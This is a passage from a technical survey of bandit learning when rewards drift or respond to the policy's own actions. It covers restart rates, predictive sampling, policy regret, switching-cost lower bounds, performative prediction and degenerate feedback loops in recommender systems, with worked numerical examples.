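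For a million rounds and a path length of 1, the blocks are 10,000 rounds long and each term is 10,000. If the path length is 8, the blocks shrink to 2,500 rounds and each term rises to 20,000, so the regret doubles. The regret per round is of order (P/T)^(1/3), so it approaches zero only if the path length grows more slowly than the number of rounds. When a coin flip resets a mean in every round, the path length is about T/2 and the bound is too large to be useful.

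The restart interval depends on P, but an operator who knows P still doesn't know how much of the drift falls in each block. The policy must therefore handle an unknown level of misspecification within each block. Hu and colleagues do this with a CORRAL-style master over copies of SquareCB. They also show that SupLinUCB needs no master when each round offers K separate actions. SupLinUCB is a relative of LinUCB that gradually narrows down the candidate actions.

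For action sets that change over time, earlier guarantees for restarted or discounted versions of LinUCB were of order T^(3/4) · P^(1/4). With a million rounds and a path length of 1, this comes to about 32,000, compared with 10,000 for the new rate. These figures omit constants, and Hu and colleagues give proofs rather than experiments, so the practical difference may be smaller or larger.

The actions available in a round may depend on what the policy showed before, as with the limit on repeated ads, but the reward coefficients for every round must be fixed before the first. This requirement excludes visitors whose tastes change because of what the site shows them.

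No policy can improve on the exponents 2/3 and 1/3 in the worst case. An example that shows this has rounds divided into periods of length H, with one action, chosen afresh each period, better than the others by about 1/√H. A policy needs about H rounds to detect this difference reliably, so it loses about √H in every period. Each change moves the coefficients by about 1/√H, so a path length of P allows periods as short as (T/P)^(2/3), and the total loss is again T^(2/3) · P^(1/3). With a million rounds and P = 1, the better action leads by about 0.01 and changes every 10,000 rounds, which is about how long a policy needs to detect it.

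The upper and lower bounds don't match exactly in how they depend on the number of features, d. For general action sets, the upper bound contains d^(5/6), while Cheung and colleagues' lower bound contains d^(2/3). With 100 features, these terms differ by a factor of about two.

An operator who doesn't know P can use bandit-over-bandit tuning, which adds the usual T^(3/4) term to regret. This term exceeds the drift term when P is below T^(1/4), or about 32 for a million rounds. The relative increase is largest when there is little drift. For that many rounds, tuning raises regret from about 10,000 to about 42,000 with P = 1, and from about 100,000 to about 132,000 with P = 1,000.

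The same exponents appear in problems with a continuous range of actions, such as prices. Liu, Baudry and colleagues (2025), in *Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization*, study losses that are convex functions of the action. Their path length measures how far the benchmark's actions move, rather than how far the reward parameters move. They also use total variation, which sums the largest change in any action's loss from each round to the next. They show that a policy with low regret on every short interval also has low regret under both measures and under the number of switches. For general convex losses, however, their algorithm with the best rates is too slow for large problems, and the regret of their faster one grows as T^(3/4) even against a fixed action.

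### Information that soon expires

All these methods are designed to keep estimates up to date, but they don't account for how long new information will remain useful. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022) call this information durability in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*. They illustrate it with a game in which a player tosses one of two coins each round and wins a dollar for heads.

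The first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails, and in each round there is a 99% chance that a new coin from the bag replaces it. One toss reveals which type the second coin is, but that coin has almost always been replaced by the next round. The best strategy is to toss only the first coin, which earns 99 cents per round on average.

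Thompson sampling draws a plausible probability of heads for each coin and tosses the coin with the higher draw. At least 49.5% of the time, it draws 1 for the second coin and tosses it, because 1 is higher than the first coin's 0.99. It therefore earns at most 75 cents per round on average. Versions with windows, discounting or change detection have the same weakness. They may estimate the second coin's current bias more accurately, but they still give up earnings to learn about it.

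Predictive sampling changes what the policy draws at random:

1. It draws a plausible sequence of future rewards for every action, given the data so far.
2. It treats this sequence as true and computes each action's expected reward in the current round.
3. It picks the action with the highest expected reward.

Future tosses of the second coin give very little information about the current coin. Even if the drawn sequence starts with heads, the chance that the current coin lands heads rises only from 50% to 50.5%, far below the first coin's 99%. The policy therefore always tosses the first coin. When rewards don't drift, a long enough future sequence reveals each action's mean, and predictive sampling is equivalent to Thompson sampling.

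Liu and colleagues prove a regret bound that grows with the amount of past information that helps predict future rewards. They also ran simulations with normally distributed rewards whose means drift gradually, and with a logistic reward model, for which they had to approximate predictive sampling. They report that predictive sampling consistently did better than Thompson sampling and other algorithms for changing rewards.

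The method needs a model of how rewards change. In the coin game, the player knows both what is in the bag and how often the second coin changes. A real site would have to estimate such facts, and a wrong model could make it explore too much or too little.

Even with the right model, predictive sampling can explore more than it should. Suppose the first action has a mean of 0.8, as in the earlier example, but in each round there is now a probability q = 0.3 that a new coin flip sets the second action's mean. If the policy has no data on the second action, half of its sampled futures start with a reward of 1 from that action. Given such a future, the action's expected current reward is 0.85, so the policy tries it. But trying it increases total expected reward only when q is below 0.25.

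### Keeping the part that stays the same

Windows and restarts discard old data even if only part of the reward model has changed. On a shopping site, for example, the effects of price and delivery time on purchases may stay the same while the effects of colour and style change with fashion. Old records are then still useful for estimating the stable effects, so the policy has fewer coefficients to relearn.

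Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2026), in *Invariance-based dynamic regret minimization*, develop this idea for linear models. They split the coefficient vector into an invariant part, which stays the same, and a residual part, which may change. The split can run along combinations of features, so a combination of two features can have a stable effect even if neither feature does on its own. Their algorithm, ISD-linUCB, works in four steps:

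1. It divides the old data into time periods and finds groups of feature combinations that are uncorrelated with each other in every period.
2. It checks which groups have had a constant relationship with the reward, and puts them in the invariant part.
3. It estimates the invariant coefficients from all the old data.
4. In each new round, it subtracts the invariant part's predicted contribution from the past rewards in the current period and fits the residual coefficients to what is left. It then chooses an action with an upper confidence bound, as LinUCB does.

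For p features, LinUCB's regret over T new rounds is of order p√T. If the old data are plentiful compared with T, ISD-linUCB replaces p with the number of residual dimensions. If three of ten dimensions change, the leading term of the bound falls by 70%. This matters most when rewards change often, because the policy has few rounds to learn the new coefficients.

The guarantee requires the invariant and residual features to be uncorrelated. Otherwise, a change in the residual part could distort the estimates of the invariant part. The old policy must also have explored every direction of the feature space, so logs from a greedy policy may not be good enough.

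If the algorithm treats a stable effect as changing, it wastes data relearning something it could have kept. Treating a changing effect as stable is worse, because the algorithm then relies on an average of old values that may no longer be accurate, which can cause regret in every round. The theorem assumes that the algorithm has classified every direction correctly.

Lazzaretto and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with five actions, repeating each experiment 20 times. In the first experiments, the algorithm was given the correct split and 2,000 old observations to use over 100 new rounds. As the number of dimensions grew from 3 to 10, with only two of them able to change, LinUCB's regret rose roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, while ISD-linUCB's stayed about the same.

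In a harder test, ISD-linUCB had to find the split between seven invariant and three residual dimensions itself. With 1,000, 3,500 or 8,000 old observations, it had less regret than LinUCB over 500 new rounds, and with more old data it came closer to a version that knew the correct split. LinUCB with a sliding window or discounting did about as well as standard LinUCB.

The simulations test how well old data help a policy learn after a change. The coefficients stayed constant throughout the new rounds, so that last comparison doesn't show that ISD-linUCB tracks drift better than windows or discounting. For coefficients that keep changing, Lazzaretto and colleagues suggest using a sliding window only for the residual part, but they did not test this.

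## Regret when actions change later rewards

Windows, restarts and change tests all assume that the rewards would have moved in the same way whatever the policy did. In an environment loop, the policy's choices change the rewards or contexts that come later. Suppose a news site shows either a sober headline or clickbait in each round, and readers lose trust for one round after clickbait. The mean rewards are:

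| Previous headline | Sober now | Clickbait now |
|---|---|---|
| Sober | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Clickbait | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Clickbait earns 0.2 more than the sober headline in every round, whichever headlines came before. But after the first round, a site that always shows clickbait earns 0.3 per round, while one that always shows sober headlines earns 0.6. Each sober headline lowers the current reward by 0.2 and raises the next round's by 0.5. Forgetting old data doesn't help, because clickbait has the higher current reward even when the estimates are perfect.

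### Ordinary regret and policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, trace the problem to the definition of regret. Write rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) for the mean reward in round t after the actions a₁ to aₜ. Ordinary regret against the best fixed action is

maxₐ Σₜ [ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) ].

This formula replaces the action in round t but keeps the history that the policy created. If the site always shows clickbait, the formula asks what a sober headline would have earned from readers who had just seen clickbait. Policy regret replaces the whole history:

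maxₐ Σₜ [ rₜ(a, …, a) − rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) ].

The two are equal if rewards depend only on the current action. In the main example, they lead to opposite conclusions. All figures below are per round and exclude the first round.

| Share of sober headlines | Reward | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |

A policy can therefore have sublinear ordinary regret only if its share of sober headlines shrinks towards zero. EXP3 has sublinear ordinary regret even when rewards depend on its earlier choices, so it settles on clickbait. Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out that an algorithm can keep ordinary regret low by reducing the rewards of the actions it is compared with. If one action ruins every action's reward in the next round, repeating it produces almost no regret.

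Low policy regret doesn't imply low ordinary regret either, as the last row shows. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that a player sometimes can't achieve both. In their example, a player who repeats the same action earns 1/2 per round. Switching after playing the same action twice earns 1, but any action earns 0 if the previous two differed. Always repeating is the best strategy, yet its ordinary regret is 1/2 per round, because a switch in any single round would have earned 1. A player can keep ordinary regret sublinear only by earning almost nothing.

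They also show that the conflict disappears in some games between two learners. If a rival site chooses its headlines with EXP3, changing our last m headlines in each round shifts the rival's headline probabilities by a total of at most about m√T over T rounds. Because the rival reacts this gradually, unlike readers who lose trust after a single headline, our algorithm also has low policy regret if it has low ordinary regret and is similarly stable.

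### When the first action decides everything

No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret if rewards may depend on all past actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with an example in which later rewards depend only on the first action. Let y be the headline that the algorithm is most likely to show first, and let p be its probability. All headlines earn the same in round 1. From round 2 onwards, every headline earns 0 if the first one shown was y, and 1 otherwise. The algorithm then earns 1 − p per round on average, while always showing a different headline would earn 1, so its expected policy regret grows linearly.

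The algorithm then earns (1 − p)(T − 1) on average from round 2 onwards, while a policy that always shows some other headline earns T − 1. The algorithm's policy regret is p(T − 1), which is linear in T. With two headlines, p is at least 1/2, so the algorithm loses at least half of the possible reward. Its ordinary regret is zero, because all headlines earn the same within each round. Better learning can't help, since the algorithm's choices after round 1 don't affect the rewards.

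An environment can also exploit a particular algorithm without making the algorithm's first action decisive. Suppose the environment repeats EXP3's calculations and sets each headline's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 gives it. With two headlines, EXP3's probabilities approach an even split, so EXP3 loses about 1/2 per round. If a site always showed the same headline instead, that headline's calculated probability would fall, and the site's total loss would grow sublinearly.

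### Mini-batches for a short memory

The theorem leaves room for guarantees when the environment forgets. It is m-memory-bounded if each reward depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. The headline example has m = 1, and so does a fixed cost for switching actions. For these environments, Arora, Dekel and Tewari wrap an ordinary bandit algorithm such as EXP3 in batches:

1. EXP3 draws one headline.
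2. The site shows that headline for τ rounds in a row, with τ larger than m.
3. EXP3 receives the average reward of the batch as a single reward and updates once.

After the first m rounds of a batch, readers remember only the current headline, so the site earns what it would have earned by always showing it. At most m rounds per batch reflect the previous headline. If R(J) bounds the ordinary regret of EXP3 over J decisions, policy regret is at most

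τ · R(T/τ) + m · T/τ + τ.

The first term is the regret from learning. EXP3 makes T/τ decisions that each affect τ rounds, and R(J) grows like √J, so this term grows like √(τT). Longer batches increase it but reduce the second term, which counts the rounds affected by an earlier headline. The two terms balance when τ is about T^(1/3), which makes each about T^(2/3).

For two headlines, a million rounds and m = 1, the bound with its constants gives:

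| Rounds per batch | Learning term | Memory term | Total bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,900 | 100,000 | 110,000 |
| 47 | 21,400 | 21,300 | 43,000 |
| 500 | 69,700 | 2,000 | 72,000 |

With 47 rounds per batch, a sober batch averages 0.60 per round after another sober batch and 0.59 after a clickbait batch. A clickbait batch averages 0.31 after a sober batch and 0.30 after another clickbait batch. The sober headline now leads by 0.29 in either case, so EXP3 learns to show it. Always showing clickbait would earn 300,000 less over the same million rounds than always showing the sober headline.

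The batch size can be chosen without knowing m, but the bound is proportional to m + 1. If m is known, the site can leave the first m rewards out of each batch's average and use longer batches, which reduces the factor to order m^(1/3). For a memory of m = 27 rounds, that is about 3 instead of 28, ignoring constants.

Batches help little when memory is long compared with the time available. If readers remember headlines for a month and the site has 100 visitors a second, memory covers about 260 million rounds, and a year of traffic has room for at most 12 batches.

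### Why the extra regret is unavoidable

Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) prove in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that no algorithm can achieve worst-case regret below order T^(2/3) over T rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. This bound holds even when the losses are fixed in advance and earlier actions affect them only through a penalty of 1 for each switch.

Suppose two actions have losses that rise and fall together, with one always lower by a small gap ε. A player who stays with one action can't tell whether the other would have been better. Only switching provides information about the gap, and even then the shared movement hides most of it. Detecting the gap takes about 1/ε² switches. If each switch adds a loss of 1, this adds about 1/ε² to the total loss, while staying with the worse action for all T rounds adds εT. These amounts are equal when ε is T^(−1/3). For a million rounds,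 the gap is then 0.01, and the player loses about 10,000 either by switching enough to detect it or by staying with the worse action.

An ordinary random walk would hide the gap, and *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) uses one for an earlier lower bound, but it drifts too far for losses that must lie between 0 and 1. Independent noise stays in range but averages out, so a player could sample each action in one long run and rarely switch. Dekel and colleagues combine movements on many time scales, which keeps the losses in range and still forces the player to switch often. If the player could see every action's loss, regret would grow only as √T, or about 1,000 for a million rounds.

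EXP3 without batches has regret much worse than T^(2/3) when switching is costly. If two headlines are equally good, it keeps switching between them, and Arora, Marinov and Mohri (2019), in *Bandits with Feedback Graphs and Switching Costs*, note that the switches alone cause linear regret. They also study problems where one action reveals the rewards of others, as when a bank learns about similar credit cards from offering one. The extra feedback makes the regret bound depend less on the number of actions, but the T^(2/3) rate remains unless every action reveals the rewards of all the others.

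### Stable policies and optimal policies

Research on supervised learning has found a similar difference between being the best on one's own data and being the best overall. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt introduced the subject in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if deploying it changes the data, as when a navigation system sends so many drivers down the fastest road that it becomes congested. Two definitions matter here:

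- A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that it produces.
- A model is performatively optimal if no other model does better when each is scored on the data that it would produce itself.

In the headline example, if each deployment lasts long enough for readers to adjust, always showing clickbait is a stable policy, but the optimal one is to always show sober headlines.

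The two can also differ less sharply. Let x be the share of a page that a site gives to advertisements, and s the attention of its readers. The page earns s·x − x²/2, where the second term is the cost of the lost article space. Attention falls as the share of advertisements grows, with s = 1 − x/2. An operator who treats s as fixed chooses x = s. Starting from x = 0, repeated retraining gives shares of 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, approaching the stable point x = 2/3.

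| Share of advertisements | Attention | Revenue | Best share for that attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.75 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.222 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.188 | 0.63 |

The optimal share is 0.5, but data collected at that share suggest that a share of 0.75 would earn 0.28. A share of 0.75 earns only 0.188 once readers have reacted to the increase.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains why the optimum is usually harder to find than a stable point. An operator can check that a share of 2/3 is stable using data from that share alone, but to check that 0.5 is optimal, they need to know how readers would respond to every other share.

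Retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. In the advertising example, attention must fall by less than 1 for each unit of x. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) explains that the improvement from each update has to outweigh the shift it causes. If attention instead falls by 1.2 per unit until it reaches zero, retraining from x = 0 makes x alternate between 1 and 0.

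Outside influences can stabilize such a cycle. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) let a fraction α of the data come from sources that the model doesn't affect. With α = 0.25, the effective response in the example falls from 1.2 to 0.9 and retraining converges, provided those sources stay constant. If they drift, the stable point moves, and regret against it grows with its path length.

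A single stable model may not exist. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) recalls an example that fits a school which helps students only if their predicted chance of graduating is 50% or less. Suppose every student who gets help graduates and nobody else does. If the school predicts 0%, it helps everyone, so retraining raises the prediction to 100%. The school then helps nobody, and the next prediction is 0% again. But if the school predicts exactly 50% half the time and slightly more otherwise, half the students graduate, and no fixed prediction would fit those data noticeably better.

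Farina and Perdomo run an online algorithm for T rounds, then pick one of the models it produced at random for each deployment. They prove that, however the data respond, this mixture is stable up to an error of R(T)/T, where R(T) is the algorithm's ordinary regret. With regret of √T over 10,000 rounds, the error is 0.01. Their learner can score every model on the data it sees, which bandit feedback doesn't allow.

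They argue that this explains why common algorithms prevent runaway feedback loops. But a loop can still settle on a poor policy. Stability and ordinary regret make the same comparison, changing only the model while holding the data fixed, so neither rules out a site that settles on clickbait.

### Learning the optimum when the policy changes the environment

Performative reinforcement learning extends these ideas to policies that affect both the rewards and the transitions between states. Chen and Huang (2025) note in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* that earlier algorithms aimed only at stable policies, which can stay a fixed distance from the optimum.

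Their algorithm deploys slightly different policies, compares the reward each earns after the environment responds to it, and adjusts the policy in the direction of higher reward. In the advertising example, a share of 0.66 earns 0.2244 after readers react and a share of 0.68 earns 0.2176, so the site should show fewer advertisements. Retraining at the stable point would leave the share unchanged.

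Chen and Huang prove that the algorithm reaches the optimum in polynomial time. Their proof requires an environment that responds smoothly, a policy that keeps visiting every state, and a large enough bonus for random choices. The bonus changes which policy is optimal. In a one-step version of the headline example, with a bonus of 0.3 times the policy's entropy (a measure of its randomness), the best policy shows clickbait 27% of the time and earns 0.52 in clicks, while the stable policy shows it 66% of the time and earns 0.40. Because of the bonus, even the best policy earns less than the 0.6 that sober headlines alone would earn.

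Randomizing over policies also achieves less here than in supervised learning. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability. A mixture of policies is locally stable if changing its choices wouldn't help in the states it visits, weighted by how often it visits them. It is globally stable if no other policy would do better in the same environments, even one that visits different states. Local stability is always achievable, but Mandal gives an example where every mixture falls short of global stability by a fixed margin.

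He gets close to global stability by limiting how much policies can change the transitions between states. If ε_P is the size of that limit and γ is the discount on future rewards, the remaining gap from global stability is at most of order γε_P/(1 − γ)³. No algorithm can guarantee a gap below order γε_P/(1 − γ) from observed trajectories. These bounds differ by a factor of 100 when γ = 0.9, so it is still uncertain how much slow feedback widens the gap over long horizons.

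### Hidden states that fade

Effects in real systems often fade gradually instead of stopping after m rounds. Latent linear-dynamics bandits describe this with a hidden state xₜ that the actions move. If uₜ is the vector that describes the action in round t, then

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + noise, and rₜ = uₜᵀ C xₜ + noise.

Matrix B determines how actions move the state, A determines how quickly that effect fades, and C determines how the state affects each action's reward. If an effect keeps 95% of its size each round, about 60% remains after ten rounds and 0.6% after a hundred. The learner observes only the reward, so it must infer the state's behaviour from the sequence of actions and rewards.

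The algorithm in *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (Choi, Sattar and colleagues, 2025) first plays random actions to estimate the dynamics and then commits to a planned sequence. If exploration lasts H of the T rounds and leaves a planning error of about 1/√H per round, the total regret is about H + T/√H. This is smallest when H is about T^(2/3), which gives regret of the same order.

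Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics*, reduce the rate to √T, up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm, Block-OFUL, keeps learning while it earns:

1. It treats effects older than m rounds as negligible.
2. It picks a whole block of m + L actions with the highest optimistic estimate of the total reward, much as LinUCB picks a single action.
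3. It plays the block and uses only the last L rewards to update its estimates, because the first m rewards still depend heavily on the previous block.

The rate is consistent with the T^(2/3) lower bound because that bound is for a setting where an adversary can choose a new loss for every action in every round. Here, a fixed linear system produces the rewards, apart from noise, so the learner can use what it learns in one block to plan the next.

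The regret bound is much larger when the effects of past actions fade slowly. For a million rounds, the theorem sets m to about 135 if effects keep 95% of their size each round, and to 6 if they keep 30%. With three-dimensional actions, the factor multiplying √T is about 390 in the slow case and 12 in the fast one, ignoring other constants and logarithms. In the slow case, the formula for L gives a negative value until T reaches about 8 million.

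Hwang and colleagues tested both fading rates on simulated data. Block-OFUL earned reward faster than the explore-then-commit method, and its lead grew over time in the slow case. The theorem doesn't explain the slow-case result, because that test used m = 8, at which point the slowest-fading effect still has 66% of its original size.

Planning is another obstacle. Choi and colleagues show that finding the best sequence is equivalent to a known NP-hard problem, and Hwang and colleagues assume an exact solver for choosing blocks. Their regret bound also compares against a sequence fixed in advance, which can't respond to rewards as they arrive.

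### When to model the state

Reinforcement learning represents the effects of earlier actions as a state and plans ahead. In the headline example, the state is the previous headline, so the learner has only four mean rewards to estimate. A sober headline earns 0.2 less than clickbait now but adds 0.5 to the next round's reward, so it is worth showing if the learner gives the next round's reward more than 40% of the weight it gives the current one. A learner that gives it less weight than this chooses clickbait even with a perfect model.

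Modelling the state also allows plans that switch between actions, which a fixed-action benchmark leaves out. Suppose a sober headline earned 0.5 after clickbait instead of 0.1. Alternating between the two would then earn an average of 0.65 per round, more than either headline alone. A site that always showed sober headlines would have no policy regret against fixed actions, but it would earn 0.05 less per round than if it alternated. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes a version of policy regret for such cases, with benchmarks that may change over time and respond to a limited memory of past play.

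The choice depends partly on how compact the state is. With three headlines and a memory of ten rounds, there are 59,049 possible histories, far too many for a small site to learn about separately. Mini-batches avoid this because their regret bound doesn't grow exponentially with memory. A short description of the state, such as one number for readers' trust, makes the state-based approach practical if that number captures what affects later rewards. If it doesn't, the learner can make the same mistake as a bandit policy, because it will attribute readers' low trust to outside causes.

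Some reward structures can still take many rounds to discover. *Bellman-Centric Learning* (2026), which studies linear bandits whose rewards depend on the last M actions, gives a case where every mean reward is zero until the learner has played the right action M times in a row. With ten candidate actions and M = 30, a learner that tries each action 30 times in a row can take 300 rounds to get its first informative reward.

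A state model also can't prevent an irreversible mistake. The environment in which the first action determines all later rewards has only two states after round 1. A learner given the rule in advance would choose correctly, but one that has to discover it by trial gets only one attempt. Where mistakes could be permanent, the operator needs information from outside the running policy, such as a trial on a small separate group of readers.

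## Feedback through the users: preferences that follow recommendations

In the clickbait example, headlines changed how much readers trusted the site. Recommendations may also change what people like. Someone who sees cycling videos every day may come to like them, and showing more of them then becomes a better choice for a recommender system (software that picks items for each user). This is an environment loop, which occurs in addition to the usual data loop.

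Critics of recommender systems warn of echo chambers and filter bubbles, often without separating the two. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) defines an echo chamber as an effect on the user, whose interest in an item or dislike of it grows with repeated exposure, and a filter bubble as the system's showing a limited selection of content. A site that shows the same five topics to someone whose tastes never change has created a filter bubble but no echo chamber.

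### Interest as a random walk

In their main simulation model, a number μ describes the user's interest in each item, and the user clicks on a displayed item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). This probability is 50% when μ is 0, 73% when μ is 1 and 27% when μ is −1. If the user clicks on a displayed item, μ rises by a small amount δ, and otherwise it falls by δ. Interest in items that the system doesn't show stays the same.

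With δ = 0.01 and an interest of 1, the average change per showing is 0.01 × (0.73 − 0.27), or about +0.0046. At an interest of −1 it is about −0.0046, and at 0 it is zero. Interest therefore follows a random walk that drifts away from zero on both sides. Ignoring random variation, an interest of 1 rises to 2 after about 160 showings, which brings the click probability to 88%. The click probability exceeds 99% after about 450 showings in total.

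Jiang and colleagues measure how far all of a user's interests have moved from their starting values, ‖μₜ − μ₀‖, and define two kinds of degeneracy:

- Interests are weakly degenerate if this distance has no upper limit over time, with probability 1. It may keep falling back in between.
- Interests are strongly degenerate if the distance tends to infinity, so that it eventually stays above any given level.

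Their two theorems concern a single item that the system shows forever. Theorem 1 guarantees weak degeneracy if a technical continuity condition holds and there is some level at or above which interest always has a chance of rising, and at or below which it always has a chance of falling. Even a random walk driven by fair coin flips meets these conditions. From any point in a bounded range, a long enough run of moves in one direction leads outside it. The probability of such a run never falls below some positive minimum, so one must occur eventually.

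Theorem 2 guarantees strong degeneracy under two further conditions. The steps must have a maximum size, and far enough from zero on either side, the average step must point outwards by at least a fixed amount. Under these conditions, each time the walk leaves a sufficiently wide range, it has a better than even chance of never returning. If it does return, it will leave again, so it eventually leaves for good.

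The results don't require interests to grow without limit. Jiang and colleagues show that they also hold for interests within a bounded interval, where degenerating means approaching its ends. If we measure interest by click probability, for example, strong degeneracy means that the probability approaches 0 or 1. The assumption of outward drift matters more. In a simpler model without chance, each showing multiplies interest by 1 + k. Over 500 showings, k = 0.01 makes interest 145 times as large, while k = −0.01 reduces it to less than 1% of its initial value. We can't determine from the theorems which kind of user a site has.

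### Five selection rules

The main simulation has 100 items and one user, whose initial interests are drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1. The system shows the user five items in each of 5,000 rounds. Jiang and colleagues ran each of five selection rules 30 times and measured how quickly the user's interests moved away from their initial values.

| Speed of degeneration | Rule | Items it shows |
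|---|---|---|
| Fastest | Optimal oracle | Those with the largest δ |
| Second | Oracle | Those with the highest true interest |
| Third | Thompson sampling | Those with the highest random draws, given past clicks |
| Fourth | UCB | Those it has never shown, then those with the highest index |
| Slowest | Random | Any five |

Under every rule except random choice, both the displayed items and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items.

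The simulation is only loosely linked to the theorems because it draws each item's δ uniformly between −0.01 and 0.01, so about half the items have a negative δ. For these, a click lowers interest and a showing without a click raises it, which pulls interest back towards zero. Jiang and colleagues say that Theorem 2 sends every item's interest to infinity in one direction or the other, but this is true only for items with a positive δ. Theorem 1 still covers the rest, but weak degeneracy can hold without having any practical effect. With δ = −0.01, interest typically stays within about 0.1 of zero, and reaching 1 would take far longer than any simulation. The error doesn't affect the ranking of the rules, because interest in about 50 items still reinforces itself and the system needs only five.

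The optimal oracle is also named for a doubtful claim by Jiang and colleagues, that it maximizes long-term engagement. It ignores the user's current interest, so it keeps showing some items that the user disliked from the start, and the dislike grows until those items get almost no clicks.

### Accuracy and exploration can speed up the loop

Better predictions speed up degeneration here. An accurate system shows the items the user is most likely to click on, and the clicks raise the user's interest in those items, which makes them the right choice again. Ordinary regret can't reveal the problem because, unlike policy regret, it takes the user's current interests as given.

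Exploration can also make users' interests degenerate faster. Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the oracle's estimates over 20,000 rounds and found that a little noise sped up degeneration, while only larger amounts slowed it. Without noise, the oracle mostly shows items that the user liked at the outset, even if interest in them grows slowly. With some noise it also shows other items, and those in which interest grows fastest with each showing take over the top places. With a lot of noise, the showings spread over all 100 items. Purely random choice shows each item about 250 times in 5,000 rounds, while a rule that settles on five items can show each of them nearly 5,000 times.

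The proposed remedy is to keep adding new items. If δ is 0.01 and an item appears at most 20 times, interest in it can't move by more than 0.2. But every round adds five showings, so such a limit can last only if the number of items grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds.

In a test over 10,000 rounds, the pool started with 100 items and either stayed fixed, gained 500 items at a declining rate, or gained five items in every round. UCB and random choice more or less stopped degenerating with the 500 extra items, while Thompson sampling did so only with five new items per round. Both oracles degenerated in every case. New items help only if the selection rule shows them. UCB shows them because it has to try each item once, so with five new items per round it never shows the user anything twice.

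Whether this remedy works depends on what counts as an item. A news site can publish new articles all day, but it can't invent five new topics for every visit. If people become interested in topics rather than individual articles, new articles on the same topic won't break the feedback loop.

### Noise and forgetting

Real users are less predictable than the user in this model. *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems* (Khritankov and Pilkevich, 2021) examines whether this unpredictability stops the feedback loop. The paper uses only positive steps, between 0 and 0.01, and adds random noise to the user's interest before each click decision.

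The noise slows the loop but doesn't stop it. At an interest of 1, noise drawn uniformly between −3 and 3 reduces the average click probability from 73% to 65%, and noise between −10 and 10 reduces it to 55%. Both are above 50%, so interest still drifts outwards on average. In simulations of 2,000 rounds, interest kept growing under Thompson sampling at every noise level tested.

Occasional loss of interest does limit the loop. In their second model, the user's interest restarts with probability q in each round, and only a fraction s of it carries over when it restarts. If the system keeps showing the same items, average interest stays below δ × (1/((1 − s)q) − 1), where δ is now the average step of 0.005.

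| Chance of a restart per round | Share of interest kept | Limit on average interest | Click probability at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 1% | Half | 1.00 | 73% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 5.00 | 99% |

In the last row, interest is mathematically bounded, but a user who clicks 99% of the time is as captive as one whose interest grows forever. For someone who sees 20 items from a topic every day, that row corresponds to losing interest about once every 50 days. Khritankov and Pilkevich leave estimating q and s from real behaviour to later work.

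### Popularity, boredom and departure

Popularity can reinforce itself even if nobody's tastes change. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Incentivized Bandit Learning with Self-Reinforcing User Preferences*, model a platform on which customers choose for themselves and successful products attract more customers who like them. The chance that the next customer picks a product is proportional to (past successes + initial bias)^α, and the exponent α determines the outcome:

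- Below 1, the shares settle at fixed values. With α = 0.5 and success rates of 0.3 and 0.5, the products get 37.5% and 62.5% of choices in the long run, whatever happened early on.
- At 1, the model behaves like a standard Pólya urn, in which each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour, so equally good products end up with random shares.
- Above 1, one product eventually takes the whole market, and it can be the worse one.

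Zhou and colleagues simulated the last case with α = 1.5, the same success rates, and an initial bias of 100 for the worse product and 1 for the better. The first customer had a 99.9% chance of picking the worse product, and average regret grew linearly.

Payments to customers can reverse this. In the simulation, a payment for choosing the better product raised the first customer's chance of doing so from 0.1% to 60%. Regret stayed linear if the platform paid only until it had identified the better product. The platform has to keep paying until that product accounts for at least half of all successes, after which its popularity is usually enough to keep customers choosing it. Regret and total payments then grow only logarithmically with time. This works only if α is above 1 and the payments influence customers more than the existing popularity does.

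Repetition may also make an item less attractive. Levine, Crammer and Mannor (2017) introduced *Rotting Bandits*, in which an action's mean reward declines with the number of times the policy has chosen it. Suppose one item starts at 0.9 and loses 0.1 with every showing, while another stays at 0.55. The best plan is to show the first item four times and then only the second. A greedy policy that relies on overall averages shows the first item at least eight times, because its early rewards keep the average up. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) concludes that if the drop in mean reward per showing is bounded, the problem is no harder than the standard stochastic one, so a suitable algorithm can handle this decline.

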